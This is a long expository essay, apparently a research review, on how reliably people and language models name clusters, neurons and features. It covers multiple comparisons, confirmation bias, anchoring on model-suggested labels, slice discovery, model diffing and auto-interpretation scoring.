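Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, blame Swift's technique. Among other mistakes, he forced the factors to be uncorrelated, although Armstrong's rules for generating the boxes made thick boxes wide as well. Using better methods on a reconstruction of the data, Preacher and MacCallum recovered four factors: thickness, width, length, and a combination of density and cost. They chose the number of factors partly by parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size.

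Preacher and MacCallum are right that the example doesn't discredit factor analysis. But they corrected Swift's analysis by using better statistics, and he couldn't have known from his factor names that it needed correcting. They also suggest choosing the most interpretable solution when the statistical criteria disagree, which is risky given how easily Armstrong and Soelberg interpreted random numbers. Parallel analysis is safer because it doesn't depend on anyone's sense of what is meaningful. On the supervisor ratings, it would probably have left few factors to name, if any.

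### Many candidates, no comparison

Armstrong and Soelberg's 20 traits form 190 pairs. If a test for correlation has a 5% false positive rate, about nine or ten of those pairs will appear related in random data. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem.

For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it what emotions the people were feeling. They tested 8,064 voxels, the small cubes that make up a scan, and 16 appeared to respond to the photographs at p < 0.001. Chance alone would produce about eight, and false positives tend to come in clumps because neighboring voxels vary together. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxel showed a significant response.

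The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Other methods limit the expected share of false positives among the findings. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues found that 143 of 490 brain-imaging papers (29%) across five journals used no correction.

If people tried to name 10,000 groups that had no structure, the rates from the BERT experiment imply that a single annotator would find a pattern in about 3,300 of them, and that two annotators would both find one in about 1,400. A report could draw many convincing examples from those 1,400 groups.

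A name doesn't come with a p-value, so researchers can't correct for multiple comparisons by dividing a significance threshold. They first need to know how often people find patterns in groups that have none, which only a random baseline can show. Suppose two annotators find patterns in 80% of 10,000 neurons and in 14% of random sets. If they recognize every real pattern, a share s of the neurons has one, where s + 0.14(1 − s) = 0.80. Then s ≈ 0.77, and roughly 330 of the 8,000 apparent patterns, or about 4%, are false. If the baseline is random directions instead, the rate is 82%, and the same 8,000 patterns are no evidence that neurons are special.

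Multiple comparisons also occur within a single group, because the labeler can notice any pattern. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted a pattern if at least three of the ten sentences showed it. If 35 unrelated themes were each present in 5% of a collection's sentences, any particular theme would have a 1.15% chance of appearing in three or more of ten random sentences. The chance that at least one of the 35 would do so is 1 − 0.9885³⁵, or 33%, which happens to be how often the annotators saw patterns in random sets. The annotators had far more than 35 themes to choose from, though most would appear in fewer than 5% of sentences.

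### Dead salmon in AI research

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on AI models' internals has a similar problem. They gave 300 sentences from film reviews to an untrained BERT network with random weights. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated significantly with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier could predict the sentiment from the activations with some success. They cite similar findings for other methods, including SAEs, which can yield features that seem interpretable even in untrained networks.

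The analogy with the salmon is imperfect because the fish's brain contained no information about the photographs, while a network with random weights still turns different words into different numbers. Its activations therefore carry some information about which words a review contains, and negative reviews use different words from positive ones. Correcting for the number of tests would not remove this kind of result, because the correlation may be real, but it would be a mistake to attribute the correlation to something the network had learned.

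Méloux and colleagues therefore propose comparing a trained network with copies of the same network that have random weights. The researcher applies the same method to B random copies and calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

In 1968, Armstrong and Soelberg similarly advised researchers to run their factor analysis on random data of the same size.

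Comparing the models with random copies eliminated many apparent findings. All of BERT's layers predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than 20 random copies of the network. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, the final layers represented the locations of places clearly better than random versions did.

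Failing this test is weak evidence that a model has learned nothing. With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the result becomes insignificant if even one copy matches the trained network. Passing is not very strong evidence either when researchers test many layers. BERT has 12 layers, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below about 0.004, which takes at least 239 random copies. Testing thousands of separately named features would take far more copies.

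Méloux and colleagues consider random networks a low bar. They think the more serious problem is non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit the same observations equally well. Neuron 221 is an example within a single collection. The three Quora questions that Bolukbasi and colleagues print all ask about the meaning of a song and have nested quotation marks around its title. Both "song meanings" and "nested quotation marks" fit, and a comparison with random sentences would support either name. To choose between them, an analyst would need questions about songs without nested quotation marks, and nested quotations unrelated to songs.

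## Does a first guess steer what the analyst sees next?

An analyst who has named neuron 221 "song meanings" may never look for examples that could prove the name wrong. Many people would instead collect more questions about songs, see that the neuron is active on those too, and become more confident in the name. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to gather and interpret evidence in ways that favor an existing belief.

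Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, point out that researchers have used the term "confirmation bias" for several habits. Suppose an analyst guesses that an SAE feature stands for "years". The analyst may test the guess only on text that contains years, where the guess predicts that the feature will be active. They may also count unclear cases as support, for example by treating the number in "a 2004-seat theater" as a year. Or they may stop after three or four examples that fit.

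### Wason's number task

The classic demonstration is Wason's (1960) *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, they proposed other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fit. The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order".

Most students first guessed something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". A student with that guess might try 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, and hear "yes" every time, because numbers that go up by two are always in increasing order. Even a "no" may not help. The set 6, 4, 2 gets a "no", but a student with that guess would expect one. The student needs a set that the guess rules out and the rule allows, such as 2, 4, 7.

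Only six students announced the right rule at their first attempt. Another 22 announced a wrong one, and 15 of those never tried a set that conflicted with their own stated reasons. The 22 also stopped sooner, after an average of 3.7 sets, compared with 8.0 for the six who were right. But Wason had asked everyone to use as few sets as possible, which probably encouraged some of the early stopping.

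Some students who learned that their rule was wrong only reworded it. One student said that the middle number was the average of the other two. After more tests, she said that the third number was the second plus the difference between the first two, which is the same rule. She gave up after 45 minutes. An analyst who changes a cluster's name from "years" to "four-digit dates" may similarly feel that the name has improved without having tested anything new.

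### When looking for more of the same works

Klayman and Ha argue that testing cases where one expects a "yes", which they call the positive test strategy, is often a good approach. It failed in Wason's task because he chose a rule much broader than the guesses people were likely to make.

The "years" feature can show when the strategy fails. Suppose the feature is active on years and also on prices. Years appear in 1% of text snippets and prices in another 1%, with no overlap. The analyst can look for mistakes in four places:

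| Snippets the analyst checks | What would expose the mistake | How often it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Those with a year | The feature is inactive | Never |
| Those without a year | The feature is active | About 1% |
| Those on which the feature is active | There is no year | 50% |
| Those on which the feature is inactive | There is a year | Never |

An analyst who tests only snippets with years will never learn about the prices. Testing random snippets without years would take about 100 snippets to find one price. The best method is to read a random sample of the snippets on which the feature is active, since half of them contain no year. Klayman and Ha count this as a positive test too, because it examines cases known to have the property.

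The outlook is different when the guess is about the right size but partly wrong. Let p be the share of snippets on which the feature is active, and suppose the guess fits the same share. Let z⁺ be the chance that a snippet fitting the guess turns out to be inactive, and z⁻ the chance that a snippet not fitting it turns out to be active. Klayman and Ha's analysis then gives

z⁺ = z⁻ × (1 − p) / p

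If p is 1%, checking a snippet that fits the guess is 99 times as likely to reveal a mistake as checking one that doesn't, because the two kinds of mistake are equally numerous but one is confined to 1% of the text and the other is spread over the remaining 99%. Most SAE features are active on only a small share of text, so checking more text that fits the guess is usually a sensible test.

Trying a name on new conversations helps catch names that are too broad. An analyst who tries "friendly tone" will soon find friendly conversations outside the group. But it does little to catch names that are too narrow, which top examples tend to suggest. If a feature is active on both years and prices, but more active on years, its 20 top examples may all be years.

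How much harm each mistake would do also matters. Klayman and Ha contrast an employer who mainly wants to avoid hiring incompetent people with a doctor who must not miss a contagious disease. The employer should check the applicants who seem competent, and the doctor should check the patients who seem healthy. A researcher who plans to switch off the "years" feature is in the doctor's position, because switching it off could also affect how the model handles prices.

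### What the usual tools show

Sharkey and colleagues describe highly activating examples as the simplest way to find out what makes part of a model active. A page of such examples gives the analyst both a guess and many cases that fit it. The page leaves out weak activations, where a second meaning would often appear, and near misses, which resemble the group but don't belong to it.

Some tools sample more widely. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking feature labels, uses 20 examples as evidence for each feature, five from each quarter of its activation range. These examples would probably reveal the prices, but they don't include any text on which the feature is inactive.

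Similarity search can reinforce an analyst's first guess or challenge it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, used nearest neighbors in the SAE's dictionary to find related features. An analyst who thinks a feature represents years can use such a search to collect more features about dates. But an expert using DECODE compared two neighboring features and found an exception they would have missed by looking at either one alone. One feature was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but apparently not on "state", which activated the other.

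Counterexamples help only if they are similar to the group's members. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) discusses a common test in which people see images that strongly activate a feature and images that barely do, then decide which of two new images activates it. In one trial, the weakly activating images make it obvious that the feature doesn't detect corn. A participant can answer correctly by rejecting the image with corn, without knowing what the feature does detect.

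### Making sense of odd results

People can also explain away evidence that should worry them. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied data scientists using two tools that chart how much each input, such as age or education, contributes to a model's predictions. The researchers planted six problems in an exercise based on census income data and watched 11 people work through it. For one problem, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, so the charts showed a sudden jump in income at that age.

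Four of the 11 noticed something odd about age. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them altered charts that made the least important inputs look the most important. This group had less confidence in the model than the others did, but not significantly less confidence in the explanations, and they considered the model about as ready for use. One of them, explaining an altered chart, reasoned that a high income made sense for a married, college-educated white person with a full-time job.

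Confirmation bias is only part of the explanation. About half of the respondents didn't understand what the charts' scores meant, and some people in the smaller study trusted the tools because they were popular. People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. In a later study, *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), most of the ten practitioners used a different tool successfully, although they struggled with background concepts such as prior probabilities. Neither study involved naming groups, so together they show that professionals can accept odd output too easily, but they don't measure how often this happens with labels.

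### Names suggested by a language model

The first guess often comes from a language model, which names the cluster before the analyst does. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Two experiments measured how much suggested labels change the labels people choose.

In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to analyze interviews about AI policy in India. Two experts worked unaided and listed 27 topics between them. The other two received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4 and settled on 12, mostly by merging or deleting GPT-4's topics. The pairs read different interviews, which may explain some of the gap. All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. GPT-4 had missed five of these entirely, including policing and surveillance, which the experts strongly defended.

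Next, the experts assigned the 20 topics to paragraphs of other interviews. Each expert worked on one interview with GPT-4's suggestions and another without. Average kappa between expert and model was 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. Speed rose from 96 to 225 words a minute among the three experts with usable times.

All four experts agreed more with GPT-4 when they saw its suggestions. Choi and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴, but their calculation treats paragraphs as independent even though those from the same expert and interview are related. If suggestions had no effect, all four experts would still move toward the model by chance one time in 16. The effect is large, but the study is too small to establish it alone.

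*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) provides much stronger evidence from a preregistered experiment with 410 online workers. The workers read excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and chose from 20 labels, such as "not wanting to get the virus". Five workers judged each of 200 excerpts. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

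| Measure | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |
| GPT-4's measured accuracy (F1) | 0.47 | 0.79, with plain text |

F1 combines precision and recall into one score, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its score rose only because the human answers used to grade it changed. Telling people the suggestions came from AI didn't prevent the shift. People who saw suggestions felt more confident but were no faster, perhaps because they also had to rate the suggestions.

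The shift would have changed a report's description of the community. Without suggestions, the label "basing decisions on data" applied to four excerpts, making it the rarest of the personal motives for vaccination. With suggestions, it applied to 19 and tied for second most common.

Neither experiment shows that the suggestions made the labels worse. With 20 possible labels per passage, people working alone probably miss some that apply, and a suggestion can remind them. Choi and colleagues argue that accurate suggestions can't explain why experts agreed so little when they worked alone, but missed labels could. To tell whether the labels moved toward the truth or only toward GPT-4's answers, we would need a trustworthy set of labels that didn't depend on either group.

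### Why shared suggestions inflate agreement

Agreement between people counts as evidence because they could have disagreed. But if they all saw the same suggestion, they may agree because they accepted it, even if it was wrong.

Suppose two raters know nothing about the material and choose among four names for each group, one of which is suggested to both. Each accepts the suggested name 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four at random. They will agree on about 62% of the groups. If each name is suggested equally often, chance agreement is 25% and kappa is 0.49, which many researchers would call moderate agreement. Kappa doesn't show whether the agreement beyond chance comes from the examples or from the suggestion.

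Schroeder and colleagues therefore warn that agreement between assisted raters is a good sign only if the model's judgment is better than the raters' own. Adding a second model may not solve the problem. Llama 3.1, another language model, had an F1 of 0.44 when scored against the unassisted people and 0.62 when scored against GPT-4, so the two models shared some judgments that the people didn't.

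### One expert who read the names first

There is little direct evidence on whether suggested names for features steer what analysts see. The experiments above used numbers, charts and passages of conversation. Choi and colleagues' study of topic discovery is the closest of these, but its experts named themes in whole interviews rather than groups that an algorithm had found. The best direct evidence is from the test of DECODE, and mostly concerns one of the three experts who took part.

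Kim and colleagues asked the experts to judge explanations of features from Gemma-2-9b, a language model with publicly available weights. Three other models had generated explanations of each feature. Below the feature's examples, DECODE displayed the phrases on which those explanations agreed. Two experts read the examples first and formed their own idea of the feature, while the third, P2, started with the phrases.

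P2 read the word "missing" in one feature's explanation, looked for it in the examples, found few matches and rejected the explanation. Later P2 noticed that the examples expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and accepted it. P2 reversed two more judgments in the same way. Kim and colleagues attribute the reversals to anchoring and report no such problem for the other two experts.

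In an unusual case of anchoring that Kim and colleagues describe, P2 rejected a good name suggested by a model after searching for it too literally. A suggestion can therefore narrow what an analyst counts as a match, as well as make the analyst too willing to agree.

Three reversals by one person are weak evidence that reading names first does harm. P2 chose that order and was not assigned it, and the reversals also show that P2 rechecked earlier work. Kim and colleagues later scored the experts' manual judgments against labels that one of the researchers had settled on after consulting a language model's reasoning. P2 scored highest, at 0.65, and the others scored 0.60 and 0.63.

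### Testing a guess without giving it up

An analyst can't examine a feature without some idea of what to look for. One participant in the study by Kaur and colleagues found it hard to judge a tool's output without a hypothesis in mind. A suggested explanation can supply that hypothesis. When another of the DECODE experts could see no pattern in a feature's examples, the suggestion "careful examination of records" gave them something to check. They went back to the examples, found several that didn't fit and rejected the explanation. A guess is harmless if the analyst then looks for cases that could prove it wrong.

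Klayman and Ha describe a 1980 experiment in which people were much more successful at Wason's task. Tweney and colleagues kept the same rule but called sets that fit it DAX and all other sets MED, instead of answering "yes" or "no". People did better even though they did less testing of cases where they expected a "no". They treated DAX and MED as two rules and looked for positive examples of each, so their usual strategy led them to the sets they would otherwise have ignored.

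The texts that don't activate a feature are too numerous to explore this way, since they may make up 99% of all text. A more practical version would ask the analyst to name two similar groups, or to name both the texts that activate a feature and similar texts that don't. Clio already gives its namer summaries from just outside each cluster, but none of these studies tested whether such contrasts reduce confirmation bias in people who name groups.

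Feedback also helped Wason's students. Of the 22 who first announced a wrong rule, ten gave the right one at their next attempt. Nobody tells analysts when a cluster's name is wrong, so they would have to find out by testing the name on new examples.

Kim and colleagues recommend making analysts read the examples before they see any suggested explanation. DECODE already placed the examples first, but P2 skipped ahead, so a tool would have to hide the suggestions until the analyst had written something down. This order is easy to enforce and probably worth adopting, but a proper test would randomly assign whether analysts see the examples or the suggestions first.

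When Kim and colleagues combined the judgments of three experts, the score for sorting features into five categories, from well explained to several kinds of failure, rose from about 0.4 for each expert alone to 0.62. Most of the gain came from having a person judge more of the features, instead of a classifier trained on one expert's judgments. Majority voting changed only 21 labels, for a net gain of nine correct ones. Voting would help even less against anchoring if all the experts had started from the same suggestion.

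One of the experts asked for a way to type in new text and see whether a feature became active. An analyst who suspected that a feature responded to years could then test that guess by typing "$19.99".

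## Is a name that fits the examples true of the model?

Typing "$19.99" to test the label "years" gives the labeler new evidence. Johnson and colleagues collected similar evidence about the labels people gave to groups of a vision model's errors. Each label was a hypothesis about where the model fails, so they looked for other images that fit the label and measured how often the model failed on them. Only about half of the labels they could test were right.

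### Two ways to find groups of errors

The study used two slice discovery algorithms. One, from *Domino*, starts with embeddings from CLIP, a separate model that scores how well a text matches a picture. It then fits a mixture model, which divides the images into overlapping groups, each with its own typical appearance, correct answer and prediction. The algorithm returns the groups in which predictions and correct answers differ most.

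Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) introduced the other algorithm, PlaneSpot, in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. PlaneSpot uses the activations of the model being tested instead of CLIP's. It compresses them to two dimensions, adds the model's confidence in its prediction and fits a mixture model to the result. It ranks groups by their error rate times their number of errors, which favors large groups.

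Their developers had tested both algorithms on models with known weaknesses. Domino, for example, found 36% of the weak slices in 1,235 test settings. Such tests show whether an algorithm can recover a known weakness, but not whether someone who looks at a slice will draw a true conclusion from it.

### Testing 180 hypotheses

Johnson and colleagues ran both algorithms on photographs of airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. The model had to detect the object, and missing it counted as an error. Each algorithm produced 20 slices. As a baseline, the researchers made another 20 by randomly sampling the model's errors, as a developer without such an algorithm might do.

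Fifteen computer science students each described 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. Three students described each slice, for a total of 180 descriptions. For each one, they saw the slice's 20 top-ranked images with the errors outlined in red, wrote a description that fit as many images as possible, and marked the ones it fit.

To test each description, the researchers used CLIP to rank photographs of the same object by how well they matched the description. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that fit, without knowing the model's error rate on them. They found fewer than 15 matching images for 44 descriptions, which left 136 to test. A description counted as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on 100 typical photographs of the object.

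| Source of the slice | Images that fit, of 20 | Correct hypotheses | Range across three retrieval methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% | 20% to 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% | 41% to 67% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% | 53% to 89% |

Of the 136 hypotheses, 70 (51%) were correct. Only Domino did significantly better than random errors. Its lead over PlaneSpot was not quite significant (p = 0.06), although descriptions fit the two algorithms' slices equally well.

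How well a description fit its slice barely predicted whether it was correct. For slices from the two algorithms, the rank correlation between the number of matching images and the drop in accuracy was 0.08. Descriptions that fit at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of these slices. Because there were only about 85 descriptions, the true correlation could be as high as 0.3. Even then, a developer couldn't pick out the correct descriptions by choosing those that fit best.

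### How a false label can fit every image

Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 photographs, each with one stop sign, and 200 of them show snow. It finds 70% of the signs both in snow and without it. Because the algorithm groups images by the model's errors as well as by appearance, it can put 20 of the 60 snowy errors in one slice and the 140 snowy successes elsewhere. An analyst who opens that slice sees 20 missed signs, all in snow. The name "snow" fits every image in the slice, even though the model misses signs just as often without snow.

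The slice shows that some errors involve snow. To know whether snow makes errors more likely, the analyst also needs the snowy photographs the model got right, which the algorithm left out because they were not errors. Johnson and colleagues suspect this selection effect explains why fit and truth were unrelated in their study. They note that the algorithms work as intended, since they were designed to return groups with many errors.

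A random sample of errors would be more informative in this case. By Bayes' rule,

P(error | snow) / P(error) = P(snow | error) / P(snow)

Snow appears in 20% of the errors and 20% of all the photographs, so the ratio is 1 and snow has no effect. If the model instead missed 60% of the signs in snow, twice its rate elsewhere, snow would appear in a third of the errors (120 of 360). An analyst could estimate both shares from random samples of the errors and of all the photographs. In the slice, snow's share is 100% because the algorithm grouped similar images, so comparing that share with 20% doesn't show whether snow affects the error rate.

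A false label may also be close to a true one. The model might handle snowy streets well but miss signs that are partly covered in snow. The label "snow" would then be too broad, and testing it on all snowy photographs could hide a real weakness.

### How firm is the 51%?

The share of correct hypotheses depends heavily on how the researchers found matching images. CLIP tends to rank clear, typical views highest. The model detected broccoli in 88% of CLIP's top 100 broccoli photographs but in 58% of all broccoli photographs. Johnson and colleagues therefore compared matching images with another set selected by CLIP, so that both sets had the same bias.

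When they compared the matching images with all photographs of the object instead, only 37% of the hypotheses were correct. In a third method, they made the same comparison but searched for images that were a better match for the description than for the object's name alone, which favored less typical views. With this method, 68% of the hypotheses were correct. Domino came first and random errors last under all three methods, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any of the percentages.

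Between 39% and 63% of the 180 descriptions could be correct, depending on how many of the 44 untested ones are right. The tests were also noisy. With 15 matching images and a true accuracy of 70%, the measured accuracy would typically be off by about 12 points, enough to push many hypotheses across the 20-point threshold. This noise would also make any real correlation between fit and truth look weaker.

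The study covered one vision model and five everyday objects, and the participants were students. A radiologist looking at slices of X-rays may recognize distinctions that a student would miss. But the selection effect doesn't depend on expertise, since an expert who sees only the errors lacks the same information the students lacked.

*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that avoids ranked retrieval by having a language model check every example in a dataset against a description. For a classifier of toxic comments, the tool can find relevant comments that a search for "Muslim" and "Islam" misses because they use neither word. This makes the sample more complete, but the language model decides what the description covers. Its results for "Muslim" included a comment about Turkey's governing party that another reader might have left out.

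### Three people, one slice

People often disagreed about what a slice showed. For the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, all three people gave equivalent descriptions of 25%, including one that showed broccoli on pizza. Only two agreed on 45%, and all three differed on 30%.

The disagreement matters in practice because a company would normally have one person describe a slice and then act on that description. For most slices, a colleague's description could have led the company to work on a different problem. Johnson and colleagues suggest that teams treat the differing descriptions as candidate explanations to discuss. This is sensible if the team also tests them, since a vote would only show which description came to mind most often.

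### Machine-written descriptions of image errors

In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested captions that a machine wrote for Domino's slices. Depending on the captioning method, 33% or 62% of the captions were nonsensical or didn't mention the right object. One was "a photo of setup by banana". The researchers searched a large web collection for photographs that fit the remaining captions, then tested two image classifiers on those photographs.

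The stronger classifier failed on 7% to 9% of these photographs. Gao and colleagues call this close to the baseline of 11% on its ordinary test images, but the 11% figure used a looser definition of failure. The classifier failed on 1.3% of web photographs of the plain objects, so the captions did lead to somewhat harder images. They were still poor descriptions of where the classifier fails. For example, "A woman sitting on a chair holding a broom" is a clear caption, but the classifier got 90% of such photographs right.

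People did better when they could test their guesses as they went. With an interactive tool called AdaVision, users proposed a topic, saw how the model handled new photographs of it, and revised the topic. The classifier failed on 28% of further photographs that fit their topics. AdaVision also searched for failures instead of describing existing groups, so the comparison isn't only about naming. But it let users find narrow weaknesses, such as a commercial detector's failure to detect stop signs partly hidden by snow.

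### Grouping examples before looking at errors

An algorithm can avoid the selection effect by forming groups without knowing which answers were wrong. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for language models in *EvalTree*. They had a language model describe the skill each benchmark question requires, then clustered the descriptions into a tree of broader and narrower skills. They calculated the tested model's accuracy in each group only afterwards. GPT-4o mini, for example, scored 75% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49% on geometry that requires trigonometry.

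Zeng and colleagues called a group of questions a weakness if accuracy was significantly below a chosen threshold on the whole group and on each of its sufficiently large subgroups. Accuracy in these groups was usually below the threshold on new questions too. In the snow example, this method would put all 200 snowy photographs together and show that accuracy on them was the same as on the other photographs.

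A label can predict poor results but suggest the wrong cause. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, GPT-4 ranked unexpectedly low on a group of requests named for "inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication". Many of these requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. A developer who tried to fix GPT-4's ethical communication could have lowered its ranking further.

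### Picking the largest gap

Even when the groups are fair, choosing the largest of many differences exaggerates its size. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) measured this exaggeration in *Measurement Under Selection* by splitting questions into a discovery set and a held-out set. They first gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a task built so that some answers took three table lookups instead of one. The longer lookups raised its error rate by 67 percentage points in the discovery set and 48 in the held-out set, so the weakness was real but smaller than it first appeared.

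They then tried 34 properties of questions from LongBench v2, a public benchmark on long documents. In the discovery set, error rates differed by at least 10 points between questions with and without the property for 20 of the 34. Only three of those 20 differed by at least 10 points in the same direction in the held-out set. With about 60 held-out questions, chance alone would produce around four. The largest difference, 36 points for questions with many named entities, shrank to 5 points in the held-out set.

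Researchers chose these properties in advance, so the experiment doesn't test names for discovered clusters. It also doesn't show that the failed properties are irrelevant. In simulations of Repantis and colleagues' main procedure with samples of this size, a real 15-point difference passed both stages less than 10% of the time. A developer with so few examples can confirm only very large weaknesses.

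### Descriptions of how two models differ

Other researchers test descriptions of how a model changes after further training or editing. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) grouped prompts by topic and collected answers from the model before and after a change. For each topic, a language model read about 20 pairs of answers and described the difference. Another language model then used the description to guess which version had written each answer to new prompts. A description passed if the guesses were significantly more accurate than chance, after correcting for the number of descriptions tested.

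| Change to the model | Values and personality prompts | Text completion prompts | Misconception questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 of 135 | 25 of 50 | 13 of 15 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 of 135 | 37 of 50 | 13 of 15 |
| Training to forget Harry Potter | 0 of 135 | 10 of 50 | About 1 of 15 |

The counts are averages over three runs. In the bottom left cell, the language model wrote 135 descriptions of differences, and none passed the test. Some may describe real differences too small for the test to detect, but a fluent description is still weak evidence that a difference exists.

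Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between large and subtle changes in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They tested descriptions on 500 new prompts. Accuracy was how often the behavior was stronger in the predicted model, counting only cases where a judge saw the behavior, so guessing would give 50%. Average accuracy was above 87% for two models with deliberate extra training, but only 63% or 72%, depending on the method, for two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A filter had already removed descriptions that predicted the wrong model on the original prompts.

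Narrow descriptions could still be very accurate. The description that the newer Gemini release uses more tables was right in 96.5% of applicable cases, and a direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. "Explicitly structures its responses" applied to far more answers but was right only 70% of the time.

These results are often better than those of Johnson and colleagues, partly because the describer saw both models' answers to the same prompts, rather than only answers selected for showing a particular behavior. The tests were also easier in one respect, because a description could pass by helping a judge do somewhat better than chance, while the students' hypotheses needed a 20-point drop in accuracy.

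A description can also pass without naming what changed. Pope and colleagues secretly instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas and ran their procedure on topics unrelated to that persona. Nearly 99% of the descriptions passed, but only about 65% of the topics produced one that matched the persona. The descriptions that didn't match mostly named related, less specific traits, and they still separated the two versions well. Kempf and colleagues tested two methods on a model trained to assume its users were women. Neither method detected this, but both detected that the model's answers had become shorter, which was a side effect of the training.

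## How accurate are names written by a language model?

Before Pope and colleagues had language models describe changes between models, other researchers used a similar procedure, called auto-interpretation, to label neurons and features. One language model writes a label, and another uses only the label to predict where the neuron or feature is active. This has become the standard way to label SAE features, since one dictionary can contain a million of them.

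### From activations to a score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method at OpenAI. They applied it to the 307,200 neurons in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, and used GPT-4 to write and score the labels. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the steps:

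1. The researchers ran 60,000 text excerpts through GPT-2 and recorded how active each neuron was on every token, which is a word or part of a word.
2. For each neuron, they picked the five excerpts with the strongest activations.
3. GPT-4 read these excerpts, with the activation of each token written beside it, and wrote a short label.
4. GPT-4 then received the label and new excerpts without activations, and predicted how active the neuron would be on each token.
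5. The researchers calculated the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

That correlation is called the simulation score. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations and around 0 if the two are unrelated.

OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of labels scored poorly. When Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure on randomly chosen neurons, with GPT-3.5 making the predictions, the average score was about 0.12. OpenAI also paid contractors to write labels and found that GPT-4's labels were worse than the contractors'.

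Scores are low partly because a neuron can respond to several unrelated things, which no short label can cover. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), describes how Bills and colleagues adjusted directions in one layer of GPT-2 to make them easier to explain. These directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. But the procedure adjusted each direction to fit predictions made from its label, so a higher score is unsurprising.

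People can rate a label highly even if it predicts activations badly. Five researchers on Lee's team rated GPT-4's labels for neurons whose original scores were above 0.35. They looked at each neuron's activations without knowing which prompt had produced the label, and their average ratings were 4.3 to 4.4 out of 5. Labels for neurons selected in the same way had an average simulation score of only about 0.22. GPT-3.5, which predicted activations from the labels, may have been a poor predictor, but the two tests also measure different things. A rater can check whether "years" fits the highlighted words, while the model must predict which tokens in new text will activate the neuron, and how strongly.

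### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the judge has to predict a number for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced less compute-intensive scores for SAE features. They argue that a label should mainly help a judge predict whether a feature is active, since most features are inactive on most text.

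| Score | What the judge sees with the label | What the judge does |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | New text | Predicts the activation of each token |
| Detection | Passages that do and don't activate the feature | Picks the passages that activate it |
| Fuzzing | Passages with some words marked | Picks the passages in which the marked words activate it |

Suppose a feature is active on the words "tight end", a position in American football. A judge given the label "American football" could pass the detection test by picking passages about football. In the fuzzing test, the same judge would probably accept a passage with "running backs" marked, which would show the label is too broad.

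The scores often rank labels differently. Across 600 features, simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with fuzzing scores but only 0.44 with detection scores, so a label can rank near the top on one score and in the middle on another.

### An audit of the best labels

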